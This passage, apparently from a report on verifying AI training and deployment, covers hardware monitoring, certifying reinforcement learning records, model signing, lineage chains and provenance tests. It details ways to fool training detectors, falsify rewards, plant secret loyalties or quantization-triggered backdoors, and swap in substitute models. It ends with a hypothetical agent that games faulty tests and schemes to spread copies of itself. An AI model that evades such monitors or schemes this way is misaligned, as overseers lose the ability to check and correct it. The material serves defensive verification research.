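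They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. They also think the system might be able to verify that nobody had trained a model to do badly on safety tests, though doing this without exposing private information would be very difficult. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers ways to build it, from software changes to custom chips.

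### Recognising training from outside the chip

An inspector can also monitor a chip without relying on its firmware, because training draws power in a recognisable pattern. The clearest sign is a brief drop in power use when the optimizer updates the weights, because the chip then spends most of its time moving data to and from memory.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. From five seconds of current, their software could distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on. They then tried to disguise the training. The best disguise was to train only a small add-on and mix the updates with ordinary use. A detector not trained on this disguise caught it 48–88% of the time, depending on the model.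 Adding a rule based on the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises made training 28–69% slower, which would be a serious burden on a large run but would hardly matter for a short one.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine measurements that NVIDIA's chips already report, such as temperature and memory use, to detect training. This adds less overhead and is about as accurate, but detection fell to 43% against the hardest disguise. The operator also controls the software that reads these measurements and could replay old ones.

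Both detectors need examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only the permitted work (answering prompts and sitting idle) and raised an alarm at anything else. On one H200 with a small model, this method caught all 188 bursts of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The method fails if the operator cheats while the inspector records the permitted work. The alarm threshold came from about 28 minutes of these recordings. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to them made the monitor miss all the hidden training, and it raised no false alarms. Checking the monitor with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem, because the monitor still caught more than 99% of that training.

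These methods suit chips that their owner says are idle or serving customers. They are less helpful at a company that trains models openly all day, where the inspector has to tell declared from undeclared training, which none of these experiments tested.

Other researchers look at the traffic between chips or at whole data centres:

- O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest recognising large training runs by how the chips communicate, which network switches could measure.
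- *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector for the power supply of a whole data centre, but tests it on a mathematical model instead of a real site.
- Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider watching for repeated changes to the weights in memory. They rate this as moderately feasible, within three years.
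- A trainer might split a run into pieces to stay below a legal threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for cloud companies to notice this.

### Hashing everything that leaves the data centre

A hidden training run is of little use if its results can't leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a device that would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would keep the data, and the verifier could later pick hashes at random. The operator would then have to reproduce the matching traffic from declared work in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one.

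An operator might try to smuggle information out in other ways, such as through the timing of messages or unused header fields. The device would therefore change the timing and replace those fields with random values from a joint coin toss, like the one for choosing seeds. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other, because optical splitters would let the operator see everything the verifier receives.

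The device would make the results of hidden training hard to extract, but it would not stop the training itself. It would depend on guards and inspections to ensure that no other cable or radio link leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

The table sums up how far each approach has got.

| Approach | Stage | What a verifier could learn |
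|---|---|---|
| Attestation of chips and servers | On sale | Which firmware and software the machine started with |
| Signed fine-tuning (AICert) | Working demonstration, 2024 | Which settings and data went into a run, and which weights came out |
| Weight snapshots in chip logs | Proposal, 2023 | Whether a sampled chip took part in an undeclared run |
| Sealed enclosure with a second processor | Proposal, 2025 | What the chips inside have computed |
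| Recognising training from power use | Experiments on single chips, 2026 | Whether a chip trained when it should not have |
| Hashing a data centre's traffic | Design, 2026 | Whether the traffic matches declared work |

### What governments have proposed

In the United States, the debate is mostly about where chips are, not what they compute. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) lists periodic inspections and location checks by ping among the mechanisms Commerce could choose. In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip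 that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away.

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Predictable inspections would defeat Shavit's sampling for the same reason.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

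By November 2026, the act was one of three chip-security bills that Congress might add to its annual defence bill. In mid-November, Rehman wrote that the defence bill's final text was expected in December. If the act passes, it could help inspectors compile the list of chips that Shavit's scheme needs, but it would not require the chips to log any weights.

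## Recording reinforcement learning and other data made during training

A trainer can commit to a collection of text months before training, because the text already exists. But in reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training data. It attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage shapes how the finished model reasons, uses tools and treats people, so it matters to a verifier concerned about the model's goals. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance. Their defence against invented data works only if the trainer fixes the data before knowing the weights that will be trained on it.

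### One update, and where someone could interfere

A well-documented example comes from the company Prime Intellect. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how it trained a 32-billion-parameter model on maths and programming tasks, with outside contributors' computers writing the responses. A dishonest party could interfere at every step of a round:

1. The program picks 256 tasks from a collection of 285,000. Whoever controls the choice can favour tasks that teach a particular habit.
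2. The contributors' computers download recent weights and write 16 responses to each task, 4,096 in total. A computer could run a different model, add a hidden instruction, or write a hundred responses and submit only the convenient ones.
3. A grader gives each response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, minus a penalty for missing the requested length. Someone could add a secret bonus for mentioning a certain company.
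4. The program drops tasks on which all responses earned the same reward, because they teach the model nothing, and asks for more. A secret filter could drop responses for other reasons.
5. The program compares each response with the average for its task and updates the weights in eight steps.

A model that learns to act as an agent also reads replies from tools, such as web pages and test results. Whoever controls a tool can influence what the model does next.

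Changing one reward can make training encourage a response it would otherwise have discouraged. Suppose four responses to a task earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so training encourages the first response by 0.75 and discourages each of the others by 0.25. If someone changes the second reward to 1, the average rises to 0.5, and training encourages the second response by 0.5. A verifier who only repeats the update with the recorded rewards won't detect the change, so they have to repeat the grading too.

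The record therefore has to contain:

- the tasks and their environments, meaning the simulated computers or websites in which the model acts, with all their files and software
- the grader's code or, if the grader is a language model, its weights, instructions and own certificate
- for each response, the full prompt, the hash of the weights, the seed, the sampling settings, the tokens and their probabilities
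- every tool reply, every reward, and every rating from a person or an AI system
- the responses that the program discarded, and why

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens, so a record of the text alone is not enough. In the system that *RollVerify* (2026) presents, one version of the weights can begin a long response and a later version can finish it. The record then needs a hash for each segment.

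Environments can also be faulty. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) ran all 14,601 of its environments before training a coding model. In one collection, 6.9% were invalid, mostly because they failed their own starting checks. The researchers removed these, which would otherwise have given the model undeserved zeros. A trainer could commit to the environments right after such a check.

No verifier can rerun a person, but human raters could sign their ratings, and the verifier could ask a random few to confirm them.

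### Did the model write these responses?

Developers usually use one program to generate responses and another to train on them. Given the same weights, the two compute different probabilities because they add numbers in different orders. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference is small but that the largest can reach 1.0, where one program gives a token a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. The gap widens when the generator uses old weights. Prime Intellect's generators used weights that were at least two rounds old, partly because sending out new ones took 14 minutes.

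Many trainers correct for the mismatch by multiplying each token's influence by p/q, where p is the training program's probability for the token and q is the generator's. They often cap this ratio, for example at 2. A dishonest trainer has another way to interfere here, by recording a false q. If both programs give a token a probability of 0.4, the ratio is 1, but recording q as 0.2 doubles the token's influence. The verifier has to recompute both probabilities to detect this.

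That is difficult if generation isn't repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending a model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that always choose the most likely token, and getting 80 different answers. The answers varied mainly because the software changed the order of its sums depending on how many requests it was handling at once. With a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed order raised the time from 26 to 42 seconds. The researchers also made the generator and the training program give results identical to the last bit. Reinforcement learning then ran smoothly without the p/q correction, whereas an ordinary run without it collapsed.

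Others have since reduced the cost or extended the method:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for generation. Two separate reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves. The method did not yet work when more than two chips shared the model.
- Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, got identical results whether one, two, four or eight chips shared the model. Generation took 22–63% longer.
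- *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a system called LLM-42, whose cost depends on the share of requests that must be repeatable. In a certified run, that would be all of them.

These slowdowns are much smaller than Open-1B's, but the verifier needs the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer.

Prime Intellect could not require that, because its contributors used many kinds of chip. It used a looser check from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025). For every 32 tokens, the computer generating a response saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer. The verifier runs the finished response through the model and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small differences. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the response, because the model can process all the tokens at once. In the paper's tests, the method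 made no errors and detected other models and hidden instructions, including a short one to always praise tacos. Saving the fingerprints slowed Prime Intellect's generation by about 1%.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) object in *DiFR* that such a fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A cheat could write any response, feed it through the correct model and submit a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues also concede that slight fine-tuning is hard to detect. Prime Intellect therefore looked for responses with too many tokens to which the model assigned low probability. It also derived each computer's tasks from a seed, so that contributors could not pick easy ones. But the seed didn't determine the responses, so a contributor could still generate a hundred with the correct model and submit the one they preferred.

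Karvonen and colleagues close most of this gap by fixing the seed for the responses too. The generator gives each possible token a score, adds a random amount derived from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. If "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.5, and the random amounts are 0.1 and 0.9, "no" wins by 2.4 to 2.1. A verifier with the same seed picks the same token unless the top totals are almost equal. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched, and a wrong seed was usually obvious within 500 tokens. Small deviations were harder to find when the generator and verifier used different chips. For one model, the standard version of the test missed a fault that replaced 1% of tokens with a random choice between the two most likely, although a different way of combining the scores caught it.

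A 2% mismatch would allow about 200 unexplained tokens in a response of 10,000. If each could be either of two words, a dishonest trainer would have 2²⁰⁰ versions to choose from. Exact repeatability is therefore worth the trouble when the trainer is the suspect. Prime Intellect's checks instead protect an honest trainer from dishonest contributors. Even then, the contributors' computers ran the programs that the model wrote, and Jaghouar and colleagues list only one check on the reported rewards, that they fall within an allowed range, so a false reward of 1 would pass.

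### How much there is to store

Prime Intellect's relay servers kept only the last five versions of the weights to save disk space, but a certificate requires a way to reconstruct every version. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found a storage-efficient way to do this for the 16-bit weights that generators use. Updates in reinforcement learning are so small that most disappear when the weights are rounded to 16 bits. About 99% of the rounded weights stay the same from one step to the next, and more than 98% do over eight steps. For a model with 7 billion parameters, storing only the changes takes 140 MB per step instead of 14 GB, and the rebuilt weights are identical to the originals.

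The training program keeps a more precise copy in which nearly every weight changes. To repeat an update, the verifier therefore needs occasional full checkpoints and must replay the updates since the last one. The table assumes a model as large as Prime Intellect's, 1,000 rounds of 4,096 responses, and 10,000 tokens per response, for a total of 41 billion tokens.

| Part of the record | Assumption | Size |
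|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 bytes each | 0.16 TB |
| The generator's probabilities | 4 bytes per token | 0.16 TB |
| Fingerprints | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | 0.33 TB |
| 16-bit weights for every round | 2% of 62 GB changes each round | 1.2 TB |
| Full checkpoints with the optimizer's state | 384 GB every 50 rounds | 7.7 TB |
| Tool replies, if the model is an agent | 1 MB per response | 4.1 TB |

The total is about 14 TB, which fits on one large hard drive. Discarded responses and copies of the environments would add to this, but storage is not the main obstacle.

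### Committing in advance or batch by batch

Most of what determines the responses exists before training. If generation and training are both repeatable to the last bit, the starting weights, tasks, environments, graders, filters, settings and seed determine every response and every update. The trainer can publish one hash that covers everything except the seed, then take the seed from a public beacon. After publishing the hash, the trainer can no longer influence the data, although it doesn't yet know what they will be. In principle, this answers the objection that nobody can commit to data that don't exist yet.

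It works only if nothing enters the run from outside. Human ratings, content from live websites and timing all come from outside. In the *RollVerify* system, generation stops once enough responses are complete, so chip speed affects which responses enter the next update. A trainer could keep responses it dislikes out of that update by delaying them.

The trainer can use rolling commitments for such data. Before each update, it publishes the hash of the current weights and a Merkle root that covers the whole batch, including discarded responses. These commitments total 64 kB for 1,000 rounds. AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, already works similarly for fine-tuning, but the customer rather than the trainer supplies the data.

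| | Commitment in advance | Rolling commitments |
|---|---|---|
| What the trainer fixes | Everything from which the program derives the data | The data themselves, one batch at a time |
| Requires exact repeatability | Yes | No |
| Can cover human ratings and live tools | No | Yes |
| Prevents rewriting an old batch later | Yes | Yes |
| Prevents designing a batch to suit the current weights | Yes | No |

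The last row shows the main weakness of rolling commitments. A trainer who knows the current weights can invent examples that push them towards a chosen target, as in the one-weight model, and commit to those examples just before the update. As a partial remedy for data that arrive in instalments, Choi and colleagues suggest drawing a new seed, and therefore a new order, after the trainer has fixed each instalment. This probably helps little in reinforcement learning. Eight small updates hardly change the weights, so the trainer can predict what each example will do in almost any order.

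Forethought describes how an attacker might exploit data made midway through training. The attacker fine-tunes a stolen copy of the half-trained model to be secretly loyal and works out how the fine-tuning changed its weights. The attacker then searches for innocent-looking data that would move the original model's weights in the same direction. Forethought suggests treating data made midway through training with extra caution and using it only if the company has tracked and vetted its origin.

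Taken literally, the suggestion covers every response in reinforcement learning. A more practical rule would exempt responses that a verifier can regenerate exactly from committed weights, prompts and seeds, because an attacker cannot choose them. New tasks, ratings and synthetic examples added during training still need full caution, so the trainer should commit to as many of them as possible before the run starts.

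### Teachers, filters and AI-written code

Trainers also use synthetic data, which another model wrote, and they often use distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher. The record then needs the teacher's instructions and certificate, which help guard against subliminal learning. It also needs the hash of the teacher's weights, the teacher's random seeds, and the outputs the trainer discarded.

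A full certificate for Prime Intellect's model would have to cover at least four earlier models. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, which was built on Qwen 2.5 and had already been through reinforcement learning. To filter out problems that were too easy or too hard, Prime Intellect had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempt them, and that model had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Prime Intellect published its own data and code, but it could not do the same for other companies' models.

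If the teacher model is available only through another company's online service, the trainer has the text but no proof of which weights produced it. The certificate should then record that the chain is broken at that point. An unbroken chain would have to end with models that started from random weights and learned only from text that people wrote.

When AI agents write the training code, repeating the run would not expose a line that an agent planted. The record should therefore show which model wrote each change, what instructions it was given, and who reviewed the change. The reviewer should not be a copy of the same model. People also often fix problems during a long run, so the trainer should commit to every change before it takes effect.

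The record also has to include the compiled code that the chips ran, because even careful review of the source code can miss a problem. In trial runs, Prime Intellect used torch.compile, a tool that automatically turns a training program into faster code. Training collapsed late in these runs but not in comparable runs without the tool. Jaghouar and colleagues suspected a single faulty piece of generated code and switched the tool off. A verifier who had read only the source code would probably have found nothing wrong.

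## Tying the deployed model to the certified run

A company could certify one model and serve its customers another. The simplest safeguard is to compare hashes. The certificate ends with the hash of the final weights, and the serving computer attests to the hash of the weights it has loaded. If the two match, the certificate applies to the served model.

The serving program runs inside a sealed virtual machine, like the one described earlier for training:

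1. The program loads the weights and hashes them.
2. It creates a secret signing key that never leaves the machine.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the hash of the weights, the hash of the program and the matching public key.
4. For each reply, the program signs the text together with a random number that the customer sent.

Without step 4, the company could keep one server running the certified model for auditors and send its customers' requests elsewhere. Someone also has to read the serving program, because it could load the certified weights but forward every request to another model. This protection barely slows a running model, but a company that can extract keys from its own processors could still forge the statement.

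### Model signing

A common standard now covers the hash and the signature, but not the server's attestation. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, announced a model-signing specification with contributors from Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signer's software lists every file in the model's folder with its hash, then signs the list. The user's software hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.

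The user also has to specify whose signature they expect, as in the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's AI work, says that security researchers have uploaded malicious models under the Llama name to show that a name isn't enough.

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, a model-sharing site, worked with OpenSSF to sign models on upload. As of July 2026, people hoped that training software such as PyTorch would check signatures automatically, but it did not yet do so.

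A signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since. NVIDIA's signature would be just as valid on a model with a backdoor. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose adding signed claims about the data, code, settings and seeds, all tied to the model's hash. They would have a company quarantine any model that arrived without enough evidence. They have not yet tested the system and concede that subtle backdoors could get through.

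### When the hash changes for a good reason

Companies often alter a model between training and deployment. Fine-tuning trains it further for a particular job. Merging averages its weights with those of another model. Pruning removes weights or whole layers, and quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, so the model needs less memory. Each of these steps changes the hash completely, even if the model behaves almost the same.

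A lineage chain deals with this by requiring a signed statement for every step. Each statement contains the operation, its program and settings, and the hashes of its input and output. The table follows a model with four weights from the certified version, A, to the served version, E.

| Step | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = (2.9, 0.1, −1.6, 0.8) | Fine-tune on customer-service chats | B = (3.1, 0.1, −1.4, 0.8) |
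| 2 | B, and another model M = (2.7, 0.3, −1.8, 1.0) | Average the two | C = (2.9, 0.2, −1.6, 0.9) |
| 3 | C | Set the smallest weight to zero | D = (2.9, 0, −1.6, 0.9) |
| 4 | D | Round to the nearest half | E = (3, 0, −1.5, 1) |

The server attests to the hash of E. The verifier finds the statement whose output has that hash, looks up the input hash, and continues back to A and M.

The signatures show who vouches for each step, but a dishonest company can sign a false statement, so the verifier must repeat the averaging, pruning and rounding and compare hashes. This takes very little computation compared with training. Some quantization methods use sample text to decide how to round, so the record must include that text. Step 1 needs its own training certificate because fine-tuning is training, and M needs one too. Together, these pieces form a new certificate for E, which is necessary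 because A's certificate does not automatically cover models derived from A.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is a draft standard for such a chain, running from the training data to each reply. It is one person's proposal and expired in October 2026. Its signatures use P-256, the curve that may already be broken, though Sharif planned to add post-quantum signatures later.

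Sharif's quantization statement lists the rounding errors in each layer, so that a verifier can spot layers with unusually large ones. A careful attacker could evade this check by keeping the errors within the normal range. Suppose a model misbehaves when weight a exceeds weight b by more than 0.3. In the original, a is 1.26 and b is 1.24, so the model behaves well. Rounding to the nearest half turns them into 1.5 and 1.0, and the model misbehaves. Both errors are 0.24, which is within the 0.25 that honest rounding can produce. Sharif cites research in which attacks that appear only after quantization succeeded 88.7% of the time. Safety tests should therefore be run on E, even if A has passed them.

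OpenSSF plans to support statements such as "model B is a quantization of model A" in version 2 of its standard. The current format needs a separate file for each statement, so a long chain of statements could require dozens of files. The group has considered putting one statement on each line of a single file, but Maruseac points out that someone could delete a line. Linking the statements by their hashes, as Sharif's draft does, would expose a deletion in the middle of the chain.

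### What a missing link does

If the company cannot produce the statement for step 1, the verifier can still confirm that A came from an honest run and that E came from B and M. But B could be A after harmless fine-tuning, A after fine-tuning that planted a secret loyalty, or an unrelated model. Lamerton and Roger planted a secret loyalty by fine-tuning alone, so one undocumented run can make the certificate for A useless as evidence about E.

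A missing certificate for M does similar damage, because half of every weight in C then comes from an unknown source. A missing statement for step 4 is easy to fix if the company still has D, because the verifier can round D again and check whether the hash matches E.

### Testing whether two models are related

When the chain is broken, a statistical test may show that two models are related, but not that they are identical. A secretly loyal copy descends from the certified model just as a harmless one does. These tests are more useful for exposing lies, such as a trainer's claim to have started from random weights after really starting from someone else's model.

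| Method | What the verifier needs | After fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The weights of both models | Works even after very long fine-tuning | Counts the models as unrelated |
| Training-order test | The order of the training data and access to the suspect model | Usually works | Probably much weaker |
| Planted fingerprint | The secret input and its expected answer | May fail | Probably fails |
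| Comparing outputs | Replies from the service and a copy of the claimed model | Can detect broad changes but misses rare ones | Can detect a poor imitation |

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares weights using the order of each layer's hidden units, which compute the layer's intermediate numbers. This order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. The random starting weights largely determine which unit does what, and fine-tuning seldom rearranges the units.

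The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, unit 1 mostly pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. The pairing is random if the models are unrelated, so even with only ten units, the chance that all of them pair with their own number is 1 in 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of units.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but was trained on another 750 billion tokens. The verifier can choose the false-alarm rate exactly, provided at least one of the two models being compared comes from ordinary training.

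Someone could defeat the test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second test for designs in which each unit has two sets of incoming weights. It matches the two models' units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling moves both sets together, so the matchings still agree if the models are related. This test has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, but it behaved as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models. It still worked after the researchers replaced one of a model's main processing blocks and trained the replacement from scratch. It also works on pruned models, and identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

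By definition, neither test detects distillation. The student model starts from its own random weights, so it counts as unrelated to its teacher, even though it may have picked up the teacher's traits.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that doesn't require the suspect model's weights. Like the memorization test by Choi and colleagues, it relies on models memorizing recent training examples more strongly. The verifier takes a sample of the training data, gets the probability the suspect model assigns to each example, and checks whether examples used later in training tend to have higher probabilities. If the trainer shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model will show no such trend except by chance, so the false-alarm rate is again exact.

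The trend is very weak, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear with enough examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. For all but six, an unrelated model would have had at most about a 1 in 100 million chance of giving such a strong result. Three of the exceptions were small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text.

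A verifier who has only text written by the suspect model can look for phrases that overlap with the training data, but this takes several hundred thousand tokens. Another version needs only a few hundred tokens, but the verifier must repeat the end of the training on reshuffled data. In experiments with tiny models, this version stopped working after the suspect model was trained further on about 1% as many documents as in the original run.

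The test can also expose a false training record. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model often used in research on training, was trained on a dataset without duplicates. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found that its memory matches the order of the data in the version with duplicates. The probability of such a strong match by chance was about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Certified runs suit this test well, since the seed procedure already produces a random order that the trainer can't choose. A trainer who wants to keep the data secret could disclose the order of only a part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

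An owner can also plant a fingerprint, for instance by training the model to answer one secret string with a random ten-digit number. An unrelated model has a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing the number. Fine-tuning may erase the answer, though. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks, which are patterns an owner plants in a model's text. A student model distilled from the original would probably never see the secret string.

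A fingerprint helps an owner catch someone who stole the model, but it doesn't help a verifier who distrusts the owner, because the owner can train a substitute model to give the same answer. The fingerprint is also technically a backdoor, so the training record has to disclose it.

### Checking a model through its interface

Customers of an online service usually see only its replies. If the claimed model's weights are public, a verifier can run a copy and compare its replies with the service's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for 31 services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave measurably different replies from the weights Meta had released. With about ten replies per prompt, the test would catch a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%).

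A difference doesn't prove that the provider is cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that even reputable providers' software can change the replies enough to cause a false alarm. A dishonest provider can also evade the test by mixing models. When only a fifth of the replies came from a substitute, the test flagged the provider about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents another test, partly in response to such evasion.

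*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for mixed replies. The verifier uses the claimed model to score how improbable each reply is. Honest differences in settings shift all the scores together, so the test corrects for that shift, then counts the replies that still stand out. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider used a substitute for 10% of replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, with 200 requests costing less than $0.16. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests never detected this in the paper's main comparison.

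The new test rarely detected the substitution when the researchers replaced some of Qwen3.8-27B's replies with its predecessor's, taken from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never caught the substitution when 10% of the replies were replaced, and caught it only 7% of the time when 25% were. When the predecessor's replies came from another provider, the test caught the substitution 69% of the time with 10% replaced.

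*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, warns that passing such a test does not certify that a service is faithful. An audit with a few hundred prompts would almost certainly miss a secretly loyal substitute that differed from the certified model only on very rare prompts. If the provider reveals the seed behind each reply, the method by Karvonen and colleagues makes a substitute much harder to hide, but it also covers only the replies the verifier checks.

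### Models built on undocumented weights

Many companies start from downloaded weights whose training only the developer can check. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warn that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in its behaviour.

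The companies' own accounts show how common this is. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, and one of them helps with about 80,000 of the company's exchanges with guests and hosts each day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid the developers, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models.

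Airbnb could certify every step from the Qwen weights it downloaded to the model it serves. The certificate would rule out tampering by Airbnb's staff, but not a loyalty already in the weights. It would closely resemble the useless record described earlier, "start from these weights and train for zero steps". The committees are concerned about China, but missing information about the original training is not specific to Chinese models. Liu and Sharma say that open-weight releases generally disclose the weights and design, but not the training data or procedure. Open-1B and OLMo are exceptions.

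Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports that the committees recommend a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in an AI product. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan to make companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Either measure would help identify a base model, but not establish how its developer trained it.

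An inspector could enforce such rules by comparing a product's weights with Qwen's, since Qwen's are public. This is much harder if the inspector can only query the product through an online interface. The training-order test needs the order of Qwen's training data, which Alibaba has not published. Comparing the style of replies is unreliable. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

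A certificate should give the hash of the downloaded weights and state that their training is undocumented. A company that needs more assurance has to persuade the developer to document the training, or choose a different base model.

### Prompts, tools and add-ons

Two services with identical weights can still behave very differently. A provider usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer may never see. These instructions could tell the model to favour a particular company's products. The *API-TAIL* test would not necessarily flag this, because it treats default system prompts as a normal difference between honest providers.

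The provider can also apply a LoRA add-on while the model is running, which changes its behaviour without changing the certified file. Search tools, stored memories and filters on the model's replies affect what the customer sees too. The attested serving program therefore must hash all of these along with the weights and include the combined hash in each signed reply. Sharif's signed reply covers the weights and the prompt, but has no separate fields for the system prompt or the tools.

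OpenSSF plans to extend its signatures to the instruction files that AI agents use. This would be fairly easy, since its software already treats a model as a folder of files. Signing these files would not ensure that a live tool always returns the same content, because a web page can change between two requests. To investigate a particular incident, the verifier also needs a log of what the tool returned.

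## Inferring a model's goals from a true training record

Suppose the verifier has repeated every training step, the trainer could not choose the seed, and the deployed weights match the certified ones. The record is then true and complete, and the verifier can try to infer the model's goals from it.

If the training record is true, nobody edited the weights by hand or trained the model on an unrecorded batch. Anyone who planted a goal must therefore have used something in the record, such as the training text, a grader, an environment, a line of code or an earlier model, so the verifier has a finite amount of material to search.

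The search can still fail, because a few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find among billions, and a teacher model can pass on a trait through lists of numbers. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography but were individually harmless, such as a fondness for Wagner. The model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. A reviewer who read those examples one at a time would probably have approved them all. A true record rules out a goal planted outside the recorded material, but whether it rules out one planted through that material depends on how thorough the search was.

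If nobody planted the model's goal, the training record may show no sign of it. The verifier then has to work out what goals honest training on the recorded material would produce.

### One reward and three goals

Imagine an agent that learns to write software. It earns a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. At least three goals would lead it to pass:

| The model's goal | Correct tests during training | A faulty test | Nobody can retrain it any more |
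|---|---|---|---|
| Give users working software | Passes | Writes working code and fails | Carries on as before |
| Get high scores from its grader | Passes | Writes whatever the test accepts | Hard to predict |
| Spread copies of itself | Passes, so that people keep using it | Writes whatever the test accepts | Stops helping users if that is useful |

If the tests are correct, all three goals earn the same reward and fit the record equally well, like the two goals in the green-exit game. Which goal the model learns depends on the training method's inductive bias. Faulty tests reward the two unwanted goals and penalise the intended one.

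A model with the last goal would be scheming (also called deceptive alignment), which means performing well in training to gain power later.

### The case that training favours schemers

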